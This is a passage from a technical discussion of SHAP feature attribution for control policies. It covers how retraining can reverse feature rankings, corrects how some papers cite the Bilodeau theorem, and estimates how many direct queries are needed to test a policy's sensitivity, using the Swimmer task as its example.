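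Under marginal SHAP, the toy policy $\mathrm{clip}(2\theta + \omega, -1, 1)$ and its swapped-weight counterpart are two such models. Conditional Shapley values avoid the conflict by giving the two readings equal credit, which ranks neither above the other.

The theorem's logic applies to any policy, but Caraker and colleagues assume that the correlated features are interchangeable when they argue that retraining must produce such reversals. An angle and an angular velocity have different physical roles, so their correlation alone doesn't guarantee that retraining will reverse their ranking. The taxi policies of Gross and colleagues behaved identically but had several different rankings, which shows that reversals can happen in practice.

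Caraker and colleagues propose averaging the attributions of independently trained models and reporting ties, and they recommend using at least 25 models. This could help a researcher who wants to know which inputs a training method's policies tend to use. It is the wrong summary for an engineer who has to explain one deployed controller, because the average includes at least 24 other policies, which are different functions.

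Bilodeau and colleagues proved a theorem about what an analyst can infer from attribution methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, as SHAP does. Some later papers misdescribe this result. Caraker and colleagues write that completeness and linearity can't coexist, although SHAP has both, and Sarpong and Commey write that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

### Asking the policy directly

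In the one-reading example, querying the policy twice answers the question that SHAP can't. Policy A outputs 0.5 at $x = 0.5$ and 0.6 at $x = 0.6$, while B outputs 0.5 and 0.4 at the same points. For Swimmer, nine queries are enough to test one chosen shift in each of the eight readings.

A broader question is whether any shift of up to $\delta$ in one reading can change the action by $\varepsilon$ or more. This requires a bound $L$ on the slope, because otherwise the action could jump between two queries. If neighbouring queries are slightly less than $2\varepsilon/L$ apart and all return the original action, the action can't change by as much as $\varepsilon$ between them. The number of queries on each side of the state is about

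$$n \approx \frac{L\delta}{2\varepsilon}$$

With $L = 3$, $\delta = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this is 15 queries on each side of the state, or 31 including the state itself. Checking Swimmer's eight readings one at a time would take 241 queries, compared with about 1,300 for an exact KernelSHAP explanation with five background states. If the engineer knows only a loose bound on the slope, the number of queries rises in proportion to that bound.

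The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of readings that can change together. A grid with the same spacing over all eight Swimmer readings would need about $30^8$ queries, or 656 billion. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case, because a policy's output can have a small bump in whichever region the queries cover least.

They estimate that about 20,000 random queries would detect a 1% change in output with over 90% probability when ten features can each move by 5% and the slope is at most 1. This number is too low to guarantee that probability, because the calculation assumes that the region where the output changes lies fully inside the tested range. If the largest change is at a corner of the range, only half of the region's width in each dimension lies inside, so each query is $2^{10}$ times less likely to find it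 and about 22 million queries are needed.

A policy with more structure may need far fewer queries. If the engineer has the weights and knows that the policy's gradient changes at a rate of at most $\beta$, one gradient calculation predicts the effect of any small combined shift in the features, with an error of at most $\beta\delta^2/2$ for a shift of total size $\delta$. For a black box, the S-LIME method of Gaudel and colleagues can estimate the same gradient from queries.

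Direct queries can also create states the robot never visited, which is suitable when testing for sensor faults. To find out what would happen if the robot were in a different position, the engineer has to change all the affected readings consistently. Measuring the effect on the return also requires rerunning the episode from that position.
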